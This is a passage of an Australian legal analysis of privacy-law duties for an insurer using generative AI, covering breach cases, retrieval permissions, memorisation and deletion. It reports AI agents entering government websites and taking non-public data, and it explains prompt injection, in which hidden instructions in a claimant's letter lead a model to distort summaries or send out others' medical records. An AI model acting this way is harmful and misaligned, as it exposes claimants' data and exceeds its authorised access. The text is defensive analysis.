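Under APP 11, an AI provider is a supplier like any other. MinterEllison's *Landmark decision* concludes from the ACL case that companies generally cannot avoid liability merely by relying on third parties. Allens reports a similar result under the Consumer Data Right, a separate scheme for sharing customer data, where a determination against Regional Australia Bank made clear that data holders remain liable for their service providers' failings.

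ACL's trouble began before the attack, when it took over systems without finding their weaknesses, so the insurer should examine a provider's security before sending it any files. It should also take as much care with temporary systems, including a pilot project that uses real claims, as with the finished system. Medlab's computers were awaiting integration and Vinomofo's database existed only for a migration, but both held real people's records.

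The insurer also needs some ability to detect and handle incidents itself. This requires logs that are kept for longer than an hour, staff who have practised the response, and a plan written for the systems the supplier actually runs. In an older investigation described in the OAIC's guide, a telecommunications company gave its dealers' employees access to customer databases through shared store logins, and so could not tell who had looked at what. Individual accounts for a supplier's support staff would avoid this problem.

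It is still sensible for a mid-sized insurer to hire a specialist firm if it has nobody who can investigate a ransomware attack. ACL went wrong by treating a narrow investigation as a complete one. A company that receives a reassuring report should find out how many machines the consultants examined and what they did not look for.

A company that commissions a report on its security should also assume that others may read it. A judge found that legal professional privilege did not protect third-party reports into the cyberattack on Medibank, and in 2026 the Full Federal Court refused leave to appeal in *Medibank Private Limited v McClure*, according to a summary by Dundas Lawyers. A consultant's list of security failings could therefore become evidence for people suing the company.

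It is less clear how much checking is enough when a supplier is much larger than its customer. A global provider will rarely let a mid-sized insurer inspect its systems. The OAIC accepts that an entity's resources and its use of outsourcing affect what is reasonable, so independent audit reports and careful use of the available security settings might be enough. Neither the ACL nor the Vinomofo case settles the point.

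### The hindsight objection

Businesses complain that regulators apply this standard in hindsight. Investigations usually begin after a hacker has found the weak point, when the missing control looks obvious and cheap. The Act gives no list of measures that guarantees compliance, and Sparke Helmore observes that clients who want certainty find it hard to determine what the standard requires at any given time. A&O Shearman's *Privacy Act wake-up call* describes a standard that changes with known threats. This adds to the difficulty, because a control that was optional when a company set its budget may be expected by the time of the attack.

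APP 11.1 requires an entity to take reasonable steps, not to prevent every intrusion, so a successful attack does not prove a breach. Justice Halley rejected the idea of "one true path" that an entity must follow. In the ACL case, the contravention began on 19 December 2021, the day ACL acquired the Medlab assets and more than two months before Quantum's attack, so ACL would have been in breach even without the attack.

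The problems in both cases were also visible without hindsight. Microsoft had ended support for the Medlab server's software more than two years before the attack, and Vinomofo had known about its own deficiencies for about as long.

ACL admitted its contraventions and Vinomofo accepted the findings against it, so neither case shows how a court would treat a company with generally good security that missed one flaw. Delay also makes fair judgment harder. The White Pages determination came almost seven years after the failures ended, and in it the OAIC acknowledged that some of the issues were outdated. The Optus trial may provide the first contested ruling. Until then, a company's best protection is a dated record of the risks it considered, the measures it chose and its reasons for rejecting others. The record is useful only if the company acts on it, since awareness of its weaknesses counted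 against Vinomofo.

### What the 2026 draft Bill would add

Schedule 3, Part 2 of the Attorney-General's Department's draft would keep the six harms and the duty to take reasonable steps. It would also require an entity to take "any steps needed" to ensure that it can identify the personal information it must protect or destroy, and to regularly evaluate how effectively it complies.

The duty to identify information could be demanding, because the draft does not limit it to reasonable steps. The insurer would need to know about the copies of claims files in its backups, its test databases and any supplier's system it controls. Read literally, the clause would put the insurer in breach if it missed one of these copies after a careful search, though a court might hesitate to go that far.

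The draft does not define "regularly". Evaluation might have helped ACL discover earlier that Medlab's firewalls kept logs for only an hour, but it would not have helped Vinomofo, which already knew it had a problem. Regular written evaluations would also reduce the hindsight problem, since a court could see what the entity knew at the time.

The draft would loosen the wording of APP 11.3. Under the current law, reasonable steps "include" technical and organisational measures, but under the draft they "may include technical or organisational measures". A company could argue that this let it choose one kind. That argument would probably fail wherever a reasonable company would have used both, for the same reason that organisational failures mattered before APP 11.3 existed.

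Once it takes effect, the new version of APP 11 would apply to everything an entity holds, including old files. Part 1 of the same schedule, which covers data breaches, would give entities 72 hours to send the OAIC a statement. They could send an incomplete statement at first if they explained why it was incomplete.

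## Security of personal information in generative AI services

When a claims handler asks the insurer's AI system for a summary, personal information leaves the claims database, crosses the internet, is held for some time on the provider's servers and comes back as new text. The OAIC tells organisations to take active steps so that an AI system does not expose the information they hold to additional security risks. The table shows which of the six harms in APP 11.1 could occur at each point as a claims file moves through the service.

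| Point in the service | Weakness | Harm | Measures | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff input | A handler pastes a file into an unapproved chatbot | Unauthorised disclosure | An approved alternative, website blocking, training, limits on bulk downloads | Personal phones and new tools |
| Transmission | Someone intercepts the prompt | Unauthorised access | Encryption, a fixed list of destinations | The provider must decrypt the prompt to process it |
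| Provider logs | An intruder opens stored prompts | Unauthorised access | Short retention, fewer details in each prompt | The insurer can rarely inspect the provider's systems |
| Retrieval | A search returns a file that the user may not open | Unauthorised access | A permission check on every search | The permissions themselves may be wrong |
| Documents the model reads | Hidden instructions redirect the model | Interference, unauthorised modification or disclosure | Filters, narrow access, no way to send data out | Some attacks succeed |
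| Agent actions | An agent deletes, alters, sends or repurposes records | Loss, misuse, unauthorised modification or disclosure | Minimal permissions, human approval, an off switch | People approve requests without reading them |
| Fine-tuned weights | The model repeats a record from its training data | Unauthorised disclosure | De-identification, a restricted group of users, leak tests | No test proves that a model has memorised nothing |

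### The Victorian child protection case

In 2023 a child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, described the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

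The worker's manager approved the report, and the department filed it. About a week later, a departmental lawyer noticed its strange language. The report used American spelling in places, and it praised the parents for providing "age-appropriate toys", although one of these was a doll that the father had reportedly used for sexual purposes. The department replaced the report, told the people affected and notified OVIC. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

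The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. Nobody could check this, because the department's logs showed who had visited the website but not what they had typed. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names. The suspect passages contained many names, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and then put them back. There was also evidence that the worker had entered clients' names while showing colleagues how to use the tool.

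The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. That number is uncertain because the reviewers could not always distinguish a chatbot's writing from poor casework. Across the department, nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The chief information officer later emailed them to ask how they used it, and ten replied.

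At the time of the incident, the department had an acceptable use policy, a code of conduct and general training on privacy and security. It had also run three sessions for managers that covered the risks of generative AI. But it had no specific rules on these tools and no training on them for ordinary staff. OVIC found that the department had seriously contravened two of the state's Information Privacy Principles, those on accuracy and security.

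The department had issued written guidance on generative AI by the time OVIC decided what to order. OVIC thought the guidance broadly suitable, but considered the possible harm in child protection too great to manage with policy and guidance alone. It required the department to ban child protection staff from using web-based generative AI text tools and to block 15 named services from 5 November 2024 until 5 November 2026. The department also had to regularly look for similar tools and block them.

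### The NSW Reconstruction Authority case

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. It had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows (the Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*). It listed people who had dealt with a program for the Northern Rivers, a region that flooded in 2022. The program offers to buy back flood-prone homes, help pay for rebuilding or make houses more resilient, for example by raising them (iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*).

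The authority announced the breach on 6 October 2025, almost seven months after the upload. It first said up to 3,000 people might be affected, and forensic analysts later confirmed 2,031. The spreadsheet contained names, contact details, dates of birth, health information and some comments on people's finances. It did not include bank details or passport, Medicare, tax file or driver's licence numbers.

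The NSW Reconstruction Authority found no evidence that the data was publicly available or that a third party had accessed it. An independent review recommended stronger policies, clearer decision-making and more regular checks of security controls. The authority has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools, limited manual downloads from core systems such as its grants software, and tightened access permissions.

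### How APP 11 would treat the same facts

State law governed both incidents, the Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014 (Vic) for the Victorian department and the Privacy and Personal Information Protection Act 1998 (NSW) for the NSW authority. Neither body is an APP entity. But suppose the insurer's claims handlers had done the same with claims files.

The harm under APP 11.1 would be unauthorised disclosure, because the OAIC treats pasting a claim into a public chatbot as a disclosure to the chatbot's owner. The insurer could not avoid responsibility by blaming the individual, because the Privacy Act generally attributes to an organisation what people in its service do as part of their duties. It would therefore probably not matter that the NSW authority first called the worker a "former contractor" and later a "former temporary employee".

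The insurer would then have to show that it had taken reasonable steps. OVIC's reasoning would not bind the OAIC or a court, but it is a useful guide because the Victorian security principle is worded almost identically to APP 11.1. OVIC considered the volume and sensitivity of the information, the possible consequences for people and how foreseeable the risk was. On that approach, an insurer with general policies but no measures aimed at generative AI would probably have breached APP 11.1. The insurer's position would be worse now because APP 11.3 expressly mentions technical measures.

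The NSW facts are less clear-cut, because neither a single upload nor later improvements prove that the controls were inadequate. However, by March 2025, OVIC's report was nearly six months old and the OAIC had already advised businesses to keep personal information out of public AI tools. An insurer that still had no specific rule, training or block would have found it hard to argue that the risk was new.

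The spreadsheet export deserves as much attention as the use of the chatbot, because someone who could export more than 12,000 rows could as easily have sent them to a personal email account. Limiting downloads reduces that risk whichever tool the employee uses, while blocking ChatGPT only works until staff find a service that is not blocked.

Even a good block does not stop a handler from photographing the screen and using a chatbot on a personal phone. The Victorian worker wanted to save time and present work more professionally, which are ordinary motives. If the insurer bans public tools without offering an alternative, some staff will ignore the ban, so providing an approved system is partly a security measure.

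### The provider's copies

An insurer can encrypt a prompt containing a customer's medical report to protect it from interception on its way to the AI provider. The provider must normally decrypt the prompt before the model can process it, and may then store a copy in its logs along with the response. An intruder who gained access to those logs could read many customers' medical reports.

The OAIC suggests that organisations search for past security incidents involving a product and find out how its owner detects and protects against attacks. These checks are worthwhile, but a product with no known incidents may have had a breach that nobody noticed. Limiting the personal information the provider holds is a more dependable precaution. For example, if an insurer removes bank details from its prompts and the provider deletes the prompts after responding, an intruder will find little to steal.

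An attacker may also get in through the insurer's own account. Someone with a handler's password might be able to read months of saved conversations, so the account needs multifactor authentication. The insurer needs to protect the digital keys that its software uses to reach the provider, and cancel them when it replaces the software.

Short retention can make a disclosure harder to investigate. The Victorian department could not establish what its worker had disclosed because it had no record of the prompts, and the insurer would face the same problem if neither it nor its provider kept a record. The insurer could keep its own log, open only to a few investigators, and delete it on a schedule, but APP 11 would also apply to this second store of health information.

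### Retrieval that ignores permissions

Retrieval can expose files to the wrong people inside the company. To build a searchable index, software usually needs permission to read every document in it. If the system then searches with its own permissions rather than the user's, a handler who asks for claims involving a back injury might receive a summary of a colleague's claim. This is unauthorised access even though the handler has done nothing wrong.

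The remedy is to check what the user may open before any text reaches the model. Instructing the model to keep certain files confidential is much weaker, because the model already has the text and may include it in an answer. The index also has to reflect changes in the source system. If a claims handler moves to marketing and the index updates once a month, she could keep her access to claims for several weeks.

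These checks enforce only the permissions the company has set, and many companies set them loosely. A folder of injury claims may have been open to all staff for years without causing trouble because nobody knew where it was. Once a model can search it, anyone who asks the right question will find it. The insurer should review its folder permissions before it connects the model, starting with folders that hold medical reports.

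### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens. Software can label one part as an insurer's request and another as a claimant's letter, but the model does not reliably follow the labels. A sentence in the letter that is phrased as an instruction may therefore change what the model does. This is called prompt injection. The claimant can format the sentence so that a human reader does not notice it, and web pages and emails can also carry hidden instructions.

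The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on what the system can access. If the insurer's model processes one claims file and returns a summary to one handler, the instruction might make the summary misleading, for example by leaving out an earlier injury. If the model can also search other claims and send emails, a hidden instruction could make it collect other people's medical reports and send them to the attacker. A leak of that kind requires access to confidential information, exposure to text an outsider wrote, and a way to send data out, so removing any one of these prevents it.

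Developers train models to disregard instructions in documents, and vendors sell filters that look for such instructions. A system can also be split so that the model that reads outside documents has no tools and the part that takes actions never receives the documents' text. Ordinary software can enforce further limits, such as a rule that claims data may go only to addresses already on the file. No known measure stops every attack while still letting the system read outside documents and act on what they contain.

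Vendors often describe a defence by the share of attacks it blocks, which can make it sound safer than it is. If a filter missed one attempt in 100 and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure. Before relying on a vendor's figure, the insurer should find out how many attempts the testers had, whether they knew how the defence worked, and whether the tested system had the same tools as the insurer's.

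### Agents with wide permissions

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement. It might open a claim, request a missing report, update the record and write to the claimant. A handler who reads a summary can catch an error in it, but an agent may have acted on the error before anyone checks.

AI agents can also threaten an organisation that does not use them. Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's agents had entered at least five federal and state government websites in Australia and accessed non-public data. Dozens of other institutions around the world were also affected. The federal government has started a rapid review of how it handles cyber incidents involving AI.

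The same article cites a multi-country survey by Delinea, which sells access controls. Nearly every organisation surveyed reported that AI tools or agents had accessed sensitive data beyond their intended scope, but only 12% of Australian firms said they could detect this as it happened. Delinea benefits from alarming results, and "beyond their intended scope" could cover anything from a harmless search to a serious leak. Self-reports are also weaker evidence than a controlled test of how often attacks succeed. The detection figure is still worrying, because APP 11 covers an agent's mistakes as well as attacks.

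The most detailed Australian guidance on agents comes from the Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinates AI policy for the federal government. It published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard in June 2026. Jodie Siganto, of the consultancy Privacy 108, summarised it in a presentation for OVIC's *Victorian Privacy Network* (2026). Among other things, federal agencies must:

- give each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires
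- test agents against unexpected and hostile inputs
- encrypt and log exchanges of data between agents
- build in an auditable way to shut an agent down
- monitor agents continuously for misuse of tools and unexpected behaviour

The guidance is for government agencies, so the insurer need not follow it. But the OAIC expects entities to consider recognised standards. An insurer whose agents shared one administrator account would struggle to explain why a control required of government agencies was unreasonable for a private company with the same kind of data.

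Siganto also recommends that a person approve sensitive or irreversible actions, such as payments and mass notifications, before they happen. This works only if the person has time to consider each request. A handler who approves 300 letters a day will soon stop reading them, so the insurer would do better to require approval for only a few risky actions and prevent the system from taking others at all.

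Some agents keep a memory of earlier tasks, which creates a new store of personal information outside the claims database. An agent that stores one claimant's diagnosis could disclose it while working on another claim. The federal guidance recommends rules on what an agent may store, how long it may keep that information and how the agency deletes it. OVIC's session also covered how a well-governed pilot can gradually gain data and autonomy without a new risk assessment.

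### Models that repeat their training data

Fine-tuned models can reproduce passages from the records used to train them, as the Yale study of inpatient records found. This is a security problem because the access permissions on those records don't carry over to the model. An insurer's claims database can let one team see psychiatric reports and hide them from another, but once the insurer has trained a model on those reports, anyone who can use the model might obtain a passage from them.

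The OAIC suggests checking whether a product fine-tuned on an organisation's data blocks queries designed to make it repeat that data, but warns that developers' safeguards "will not be foolproof". An output filter can catch a policy number, which has a fixed format, much more easily than a description of someone's mental breakdown. An insurer could limit the model to staff already allowed to see all the training files, and store the weights as securely as the files themselves. For most tasks it is safer to leave personal information out of training and supply it through retrieval, where access permissions still apply.

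If a general model that the provider trained on other people's data repeats a stranger's details to a handler, the insurer has not failed to protect those details, because it did not previously hold them. But if the handler saves them to a claims file, the insurer has collected them, and APP 11 applies from then on.

### What is reasonable when no defence is complete

APP 11.1 does not require perfect security, but an insurer that uses a generative AI model still has to decide how much personal information the model can access. Prompt injection makes this decision difficult because the insurer knows from the start that its filters will sometimes fail.

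Strict limits on access work even when the filters fail, because a model cannot disclose a file it cannot open, however cleverly someone writes the hidden instruction. Limits are also easier to prove in court, where an insurer can produce a list of permissions but can describe a model's behaviour only in terms of probability. They often take away little that the system needs. For example, a system that summarises one claim at a time does not need to search the other files.

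Limits on a model's access to personal information make some tasks harder to do well. To detect organised fraud, a model may have to compare thousands of claims. A model that cannot see a claimant's earlier injuries may produce an incomplete summary, which may lead a handler to make a worse decision about the claimant. Supporters of broader access can add that staff make mistakes too. IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* attributes 194 of the breaches notified in Australia between July and December 2025 to human error. The law accepts some risk from employees, so it would be odd to require perfection from software.

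That comparison is fair for a tool that helps one handler with one file. It is less convincing for an agent with wide permissions. A handler who emails the wrong address usually exposes one claimant, while a misdirected agent could send out thousands of files before anyone noticed. An outsider can also deliberately cause the agent's mistake, and repeat the attack once it works.

Accepting the remaining risk seems reasonable for the insurer's summaries if the model can access only the relevant file, cannot send anything out and returns its answer to a handler who can already open that file. Filters alone seem unlikely to be enough for an agent that reads incoming mail, searches every claim and sends messages without approval. Fraud detection lies between the two. The insurer could run it on coded data in a system with no outside connection, and let investigators look up the names.

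Sometimes the reasonable step is not to use the tool. The OAIC tells organisations not to adopt AI products "simply because they are available", and OVIC thought a ban was the only adequate control for child protection staff.

### When an AI leak is an eligible data breach

The Act's notification scheme covers unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and loss. A breach is eligible if a reasonable person would conclude that it is likely to cause serious harm to at least one of the people affected. Relevant matters include how sensitive the information is, who obtained it and whether encryption or a similar measure protects it. If the entity acts quickly enough that serious harm is no longer likely, it need not notify anyone.

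Different AI leaks give different answers:

- **A colleague sees the wrong file through retrieval.** Serious harm is unlikely if the colleague reports it and keeps it confidential. It would be more likely if the file revealed the new address of a former partner who had fled from him.
- **A handler pastes a medical report into a public chatbot.** The answer depends on whether the provider keeps the prompt, trains on it or lets staff read it, and on whether the insurer can have it deleted.
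- **Hidden instructions send medical reports to an unknown person.** This is almost certainly an eligible data breach, because the recipient went to some trouble to steal the reports.
- **A model repeats a claimant's record to other users.** The insurer would need to know who saw it, and may be unable to find out.

The NSW breach shows that it can be unclear whether an entity must notify when personal information is entered into a chatbot. The NSW Reconstruction Authority considered the risk of misuse low but still reported the breach to the state's Privacy Commissioner and notified the people affected. An APP entity with the same facts could argue that serious harm was unlikely and that it did not need to notify. That would be risky with health information and dates of birth, particularly when the authority initially said in *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* that it could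 not rule out that some information had become public.

An entity with reasonable grounds to suspect an eligible data breach must assess it promptly and take all reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe that a breach has occurred, it must give the OAIC a statement as soon as practicable and then notify the people affected, or publish the statement if it cannot practicably contact them. The insurer cannot wait for certainty, so if its logs record that a handler visited a chatbot but not what she typed, it must draw conclusions from other evidence, as OVIC did.

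A breach at the provider can also trigger the insurer's duties. When both companies hold the information, a notification by one can cover both, but the claimants are the insurer's customers and have probably never heard of the provider. If the insurer disclosed the files overseas under APP 8, the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme treats it as still holding them. The insurer's contract should therefore require the provider to report incidents quickly and identify whose prompts were involved.

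The Notifiable Data Breaches scheme works less well when another company's AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems. The organisation must notify the people affected, but the agent's developer may be the first to know about the breach. According to Information Age, OpenAI and Anthropic have welcomed clearer rules on notification, and Rebecca Robertson of the legal technology firm Quillio argues that AI companies should have to tell affected users directly. Direct notification could save time, although a developer may not know whose records its agent opened.

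### Breach statistics

The OAIC received 1,205 data breach notifications in 2025, the most since the scheme began in 2018 and 8% more than in 2024, according to its *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*. Malicious or criminal activity caused 716 of the breaches. Health service providers reported 225, more than any other sector, followed by financial services with 157.

On 26 October 2026, the OAIC (2026) announced that data breach notifications were still rising and that large-scale breaches had increased. Sanjose (2026) reports in *Mega breaches nearly triple as health sector tops Australia's data breach count* that breaches affecting more than a million people rose from 4 to 11.

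These totals are a poor measure of how often personal information leaks through AI tools. An upload to a chatbot would probably count as human error, in the same category as misaddressed emails. The scheme also records only breaches that an entity discovered and judged likely to cause serious harm, and these leaks are easy to miss.

### The proposed 72-hour rule

The 72-hour limit in the 2026 draft Bill would replace the current duty to give the OAIC a statement as soon as practicable. The judge in the Australian Clinical Labs case thought two or three days would have been enough there, and the draft would make a similar period the general deadline.

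The security firm Adaca analysed almost 4,800 notifications made between 2022 and mid-2026. Information Age reports that government bodies took an average of 108 days to notify the OAIC, compared with three days in 11 other industries. It also reports that organisations disclosed only 38.4% of breaches in the first half of 2026 within ten days. If that share covers all sectors, three days cannot be typical of private companies, so the average is weak evidence that most of them could already meet the deadline.

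The draft's option of sending an incomplete statement at first matters a great deal for AI leaks. Within three days, the insurer might know that an agent had sent out claims files but not which ones, or might still be waiting for the provider to search its logs. If the provider's contract allowed it five business days to report incidents, the insurer could still be waiting for facts after its three-day deadline, so it would need to renegotiate that term before the rule took effect.

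## Deletion, access and correction when a model has learned the data

APP 11.2 also requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify personal information once the organisation no longer needs it for any purpose the APPs permit. The Act sets no fixed period, so how long an organisation can keep each copy depends on what that copy is for. An insurer may need a medical report for years in case the claimant disputes its decision, but it rarely needs the prompt that contained the report once a handler has checked the resulting summary.

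The duty covers every copy the organisation holds, including archives, backups and copies on a supplier's machines that the organisation has the right to deal with. If the organisation has told a cloud company to destroy information, the OAIC expects the organisation to take steps to verify that the company did so. A contract term requiring deletion within 30 days does not show that the deletion happened. The insurer could ask its AI provider for a dated confirmation that lists the logs and backups covered, and then try to open a deleted conversation from its own administrator account.

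An organisation need not destroy information that an Australian law or a court order requires it to keep. APP 11.2 also does not apply to Commonwealth records, which include most or all of the personal information that federal agencies hold and sometimes information that their contractors hold. The Archives Act 1983 governs these records, and an agency can generally destroy them only on limited grounds, such as permission from the National Archives or a "normal administrative practice". An agency that buys a chatbot with automatic deletion must therefore check that it may lawfully delete the logs.

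### Chat logs, retrieval indexes and fine-tuning sets

Chat logs are ordinary database entries, which software can find by user, date or claim number. The difficulty is that copies of one conversation may be in the handler's history, the provider's logs, the insurer's investigation log and several backups. A company often cannot pick a single conversation out of a backup, but it can let old backups expire on a schedule and keep a list of deletions to repeat if it restores a backup.

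A retrieval index contains passages from claims files along with their embeddings. Deleting a file from the claims database does not remove its passages from the index unless the software links the two. Some databases also hide a deleted entry first and erase it later. A simple check is to search the index for a distinctive phrase from the deleted file.

A company can delete examples from a fine-tuning set if it recorded which claim each example came from. The OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models* suggests that developers keep records of their data sources to handle access, correction and withdrawn consent. Deleting the whole set immediately after training can cause a problem, because the company needs the other examples to retrain the model without one person's data, and needs that person's record to test whether the model still repeats it. This is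 a reasonable argument for keeping the set under tight access for a defined period, but not indefinitely.

### Why model weights are different

Each training step adjusts many parameters at once, and later records adjust the same parameters again, so the model has no separate entry for a particular claimant that anyone could find and delete. The OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products* warns that it may be impossible to remove personal information from an AI system once someone has entered it. This warning is fair for model weights but too pessimistic for a chat log that the customer controls.

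APP 11.2 applies to weights only if they contain personal information, and Australian law has not settled whether they do. Suppose they do, and the insurer must now destroy one of the 20,000 closed claims on which it fine-tuned its own copy of a model. It can always delete the whole model, but it is difficult to remove one claimant's information while keeping everything else the model learned.

### Whether an output filter puts the data "beyond use"

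Where an organisation cannot irretrievably destroy electronic information, the OAIC accepts putting it "beyond use" instead, provided four conditions are met. The table applies these conditions to the insurer's model, first in daily use with a filter that blocks the claimant's details, and then offline in locked storage.

| Condition | In daily use with a filter | Offline in locked storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
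| The organisation cannot use or disclose the information, and will not try to | Doubtful, because filters miss things and the insurer can switch them off | Probably met |
| It cannot give any other entity access | Met only if no outsider can use or copy the model | Met if no other copies exist |
| It has appropriate security, including access controls, logs and audit trails | Achievable | Achievable |
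| It commits to taking reasonable steps to destroy the information if this becomes possible | Hard to reconcile with a decision not to retrain | Achievable, but deleting the model would be simpler |

These conditions may not become relevant to the insurer, because the OAIC expects destruction to be impossible only in very limited circumstances, such as when it would also destroy other information that the organisation is required to retain. No law requires the insurer to keep a model that summarises claims. It could delete the model and fine-tune the original version again without the claim. Cost matters only if the burden would be excessive, so a filter alone would probably not satisfy APP 11.2 for a small fine-tuned model.

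The developer of a large general model has a better argument that retraining it for one person would be excessive. The developer would then have to rely on the limits of what "reasonable steps" requires, because a model in constant use is hard to describe as "beyond use".

De-identification may be more promising than deletion. If changing the weights could ensure that nobody could reasonably identify the claimant from them, the developer would comply with APP 11.2 without proving that every trace of the data was gone.

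### Retraining, unlearning and filtering

Retraining is the most reliable method. The developer starts from a version of the model that never processed the record and trains it on everything else. This may be routine for 20,000 claims, but fully retraining a large general model for each request would be extremely expensive. Developers can instead collect requests and handle them together in the next version.

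They can also plan for deletion. The insurer might divide its claims into 20 groups of 1,000 and train a small add-on set of parameters for each group. To remove one claim, it would then retrain only that group's add-on, using about 5% of the data. But each add-on would learn from fewer examples, which may make the summaries worse. Retraining also wouldn't change old copies of the model or remove a claimant's details from her husband's file.

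Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular records by changing the existing model. In ordinary training, the model receives a penalty of −log *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct one. Training lowers this penalty. A common unlearning method raises it for the records to be forgotten and keeps lowering it for a sample of the others. In effect, the developer minimises

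*L*(keep) − λ*L*(forget),

where *L* is the average penalty and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. If λ is too small, the record remains, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its work. Ideally, the result would behave like a model that had never trained on the record.

It is difficult to confirm that a model no longer retains a record. The model may stop producing the record in response to test prompts but still produce it when the request is worded differently. Researchers have also recovered supposedly deleted material by briefly training a model again or by compressing its parameters.

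In the Yale study of inpatient records, the fine-tuned model reproduced its training records about twelve times as often with the longest passages as with the shortest. The study did not test unlearning, but it shows how a developer that tested only short passages could report a match rate near zero and miss most of what remained. A sensible target would be the match rate before fine-tuning rather than zero, because a model can complete some standard medical wording without having memorised it. A much lower rate would also be a concern, because output that conspicuously omits one patient's details may reveal that the patient was in the training data.

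An output filter is quick to install and leaves the model's weights unchanged. However, to block a claimant's name, the company may have to keep the name on a list, which is a new record about her. The filter may also block harmless answers about other people with the same name. Filtering is most useful as a temporary measure until the developer can retrain the model.

### Access to logs, inferences and models

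APP 12 gives people a right to see the personal information an organisation holds about them. An insurance claimant, for example, does not have to use a form or mention the Privacy Act when asking for access. The OAIC says an organisation should generally respond within 30 days. If the insurer controls records that its AI provider stores, it must deal with the request itself rather than refer the claimant to the provider.

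Such a request covers any chat logs the insurer still has about her claim. The logs include the handler's prompts as well as the model's answers, so she might learn that the handler asked the model whether she was exaggerating her back pain. A pseudonymous user of a public chatbot can also seek access if they can show that the account is theirs.

Organisations have ten grounds for refusing access. One covers "evaluative information" from a commercially sensitive decision, and it might protect a fraud score but not the medical reports behind it. Another might cover a suggested settlement figure while the insurer is negotiating with the claimant. The model's inference that a customer has a mobility impairment is harder to withhold, because it is an opinion about her health and reveals little about the insurer's commercial methods. Before refusing access, the insurer should consider whether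 it could release a redacted version of the document.

It is much less clear what access to a model would involve. A copy of the weights would be unreadable to her and might expose other people's information. The developer could prompt the model about her and send her the answers, but these would be newly generated, might change each time and might include guesses. None of the ten grounds for refusing access expressly covers technical impossibility. If the weights are a record containing her information, the developer may have a duty it cannot properly perform.

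The 2026 draft Bill would add an exception where access remains unreasonable or impracticable "due to technical impossibility or infeasibility" after the organisation has taken reasonable steps. The Attorney-General's Department says an organisation that deliberately designed its systems to make access impossible is unlikely to qualify.

### Correcting a model that may repeat the error

Under APP 13, an organisation must take reasonable steps to correct personal information that is wrong, outdated, incomplete, irrelevant or misleading, given the purpose for which it is held. It must do this free of charge when the person asks, and also when it discovers the error itself. If the insurer's model invents a fraud conviction for a claimant and a handler notices, the insurer should act to correct the error without waiting for her to complain.

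Deleting the sentence from the summary may not be enough, because the model could generate the false statement about a conviction again. The insurer could add a verified note to the claims file, set the retrieval software to always include that note in the prompt, and have a person check the next summary. If the insurer had sent the false statement to another APP entity, such as a reinsurer, she could ask the insurer to pass on the correction.

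An inference can be harder to dispute. According to the OAIC, a third party's opinion is not inaccurate merely because the individual disagrees with it, provided the record presents it as an opinion and it is an informed assessment. By analogy, the insurer could defend a model's inference if the file labelled it as an inference and contained real evidence for it. An unsupported guess would fail that test even if it were labelled as an inference.

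If the insurer refuses a correction, the claimant can ask it to attach a statement of her objection in a way that makes the statement apparent to anyone using the information. If an AI summary of the file leaves the statement out, a handler who reads only the summary won't see it. The insurer's software should therefore add the statement to every summary automatically.

Agencies also generally cannot alter Commonwealth records freely, so they may have to keep the incorrect version and attach a note with the correct information.

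The hardest case is a general model that makes false statements about someone when members of the public ask about her. The OAIC suggests that developers have a process for updating a system when its training data or output is wrong, and mentions output filters and reference databases as possible measures. The right remedy depends on the error. Someone the model falsely accuses of a crime may be content if it says nothing about her, while a doctor whose old qualifications it lists needs it to give the new ones.

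The developer might reply that it holds the model to generate text, not to record facts about individuals, so APP 13's test, which measures accuracy against the purpose for which information is held, does not fit. That argument is weaker if the developer markets the product as a way to find information.

A few correct answers are weak evidence that a model has stopped repeating an error, whatever the developer has done to fix it. If the model still repeats the error once in every 50 answers, a tester who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of not seeing it. The tester would need about 150 answers without the error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 50, and that result would apply only to the wording tested.

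### The proposed right to erasure

The APPs do not currently give people a general right to have information deleted on request, although European and Californian law do, with exceptions. The Attorney-General's Department's draft would add APP 14, which would require a "large digital platform" to destroy personal information about anyone who asked. De-identifying the information would not be enough. The platform would have to act within a reasonable period, tell the person what it had destroyed and explain any refusal.

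A large digital platform would have to provide a social media service, a "relevant electronic service" or a "designated internet service", as the Online Safety Act 2021 defines them. It would also need to meet at least one of these conditions:

- its corporate group had worldwide revenue of at least A$500 million in the previous financial year
- its service had an average of at least 2.5 million monthly users in Australia that year
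- the government had prescribed it by regulation

The department's consultation paper gives messaging, email, gaming and streaming as examples of covered services. It does not list AI chatbots, but the categories are broad. A chatbot that the public uses through a website or app would probably be a designated internet service. OpenAI and Google would easily meet the revenue test. A start-up with two million Australian users and little revenue would not be covered unless the government prescribed it. The insurer in the working case would probably fall below both thresholds.

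The right would not cover information that a platform holds only as a processor for another company. A claimant could therefore ask a chatbot company to delete her own conversations, but not the prompts it processes on the insurer's instructions. For those, she would still depend on the insurer's duty under APP 11.2.

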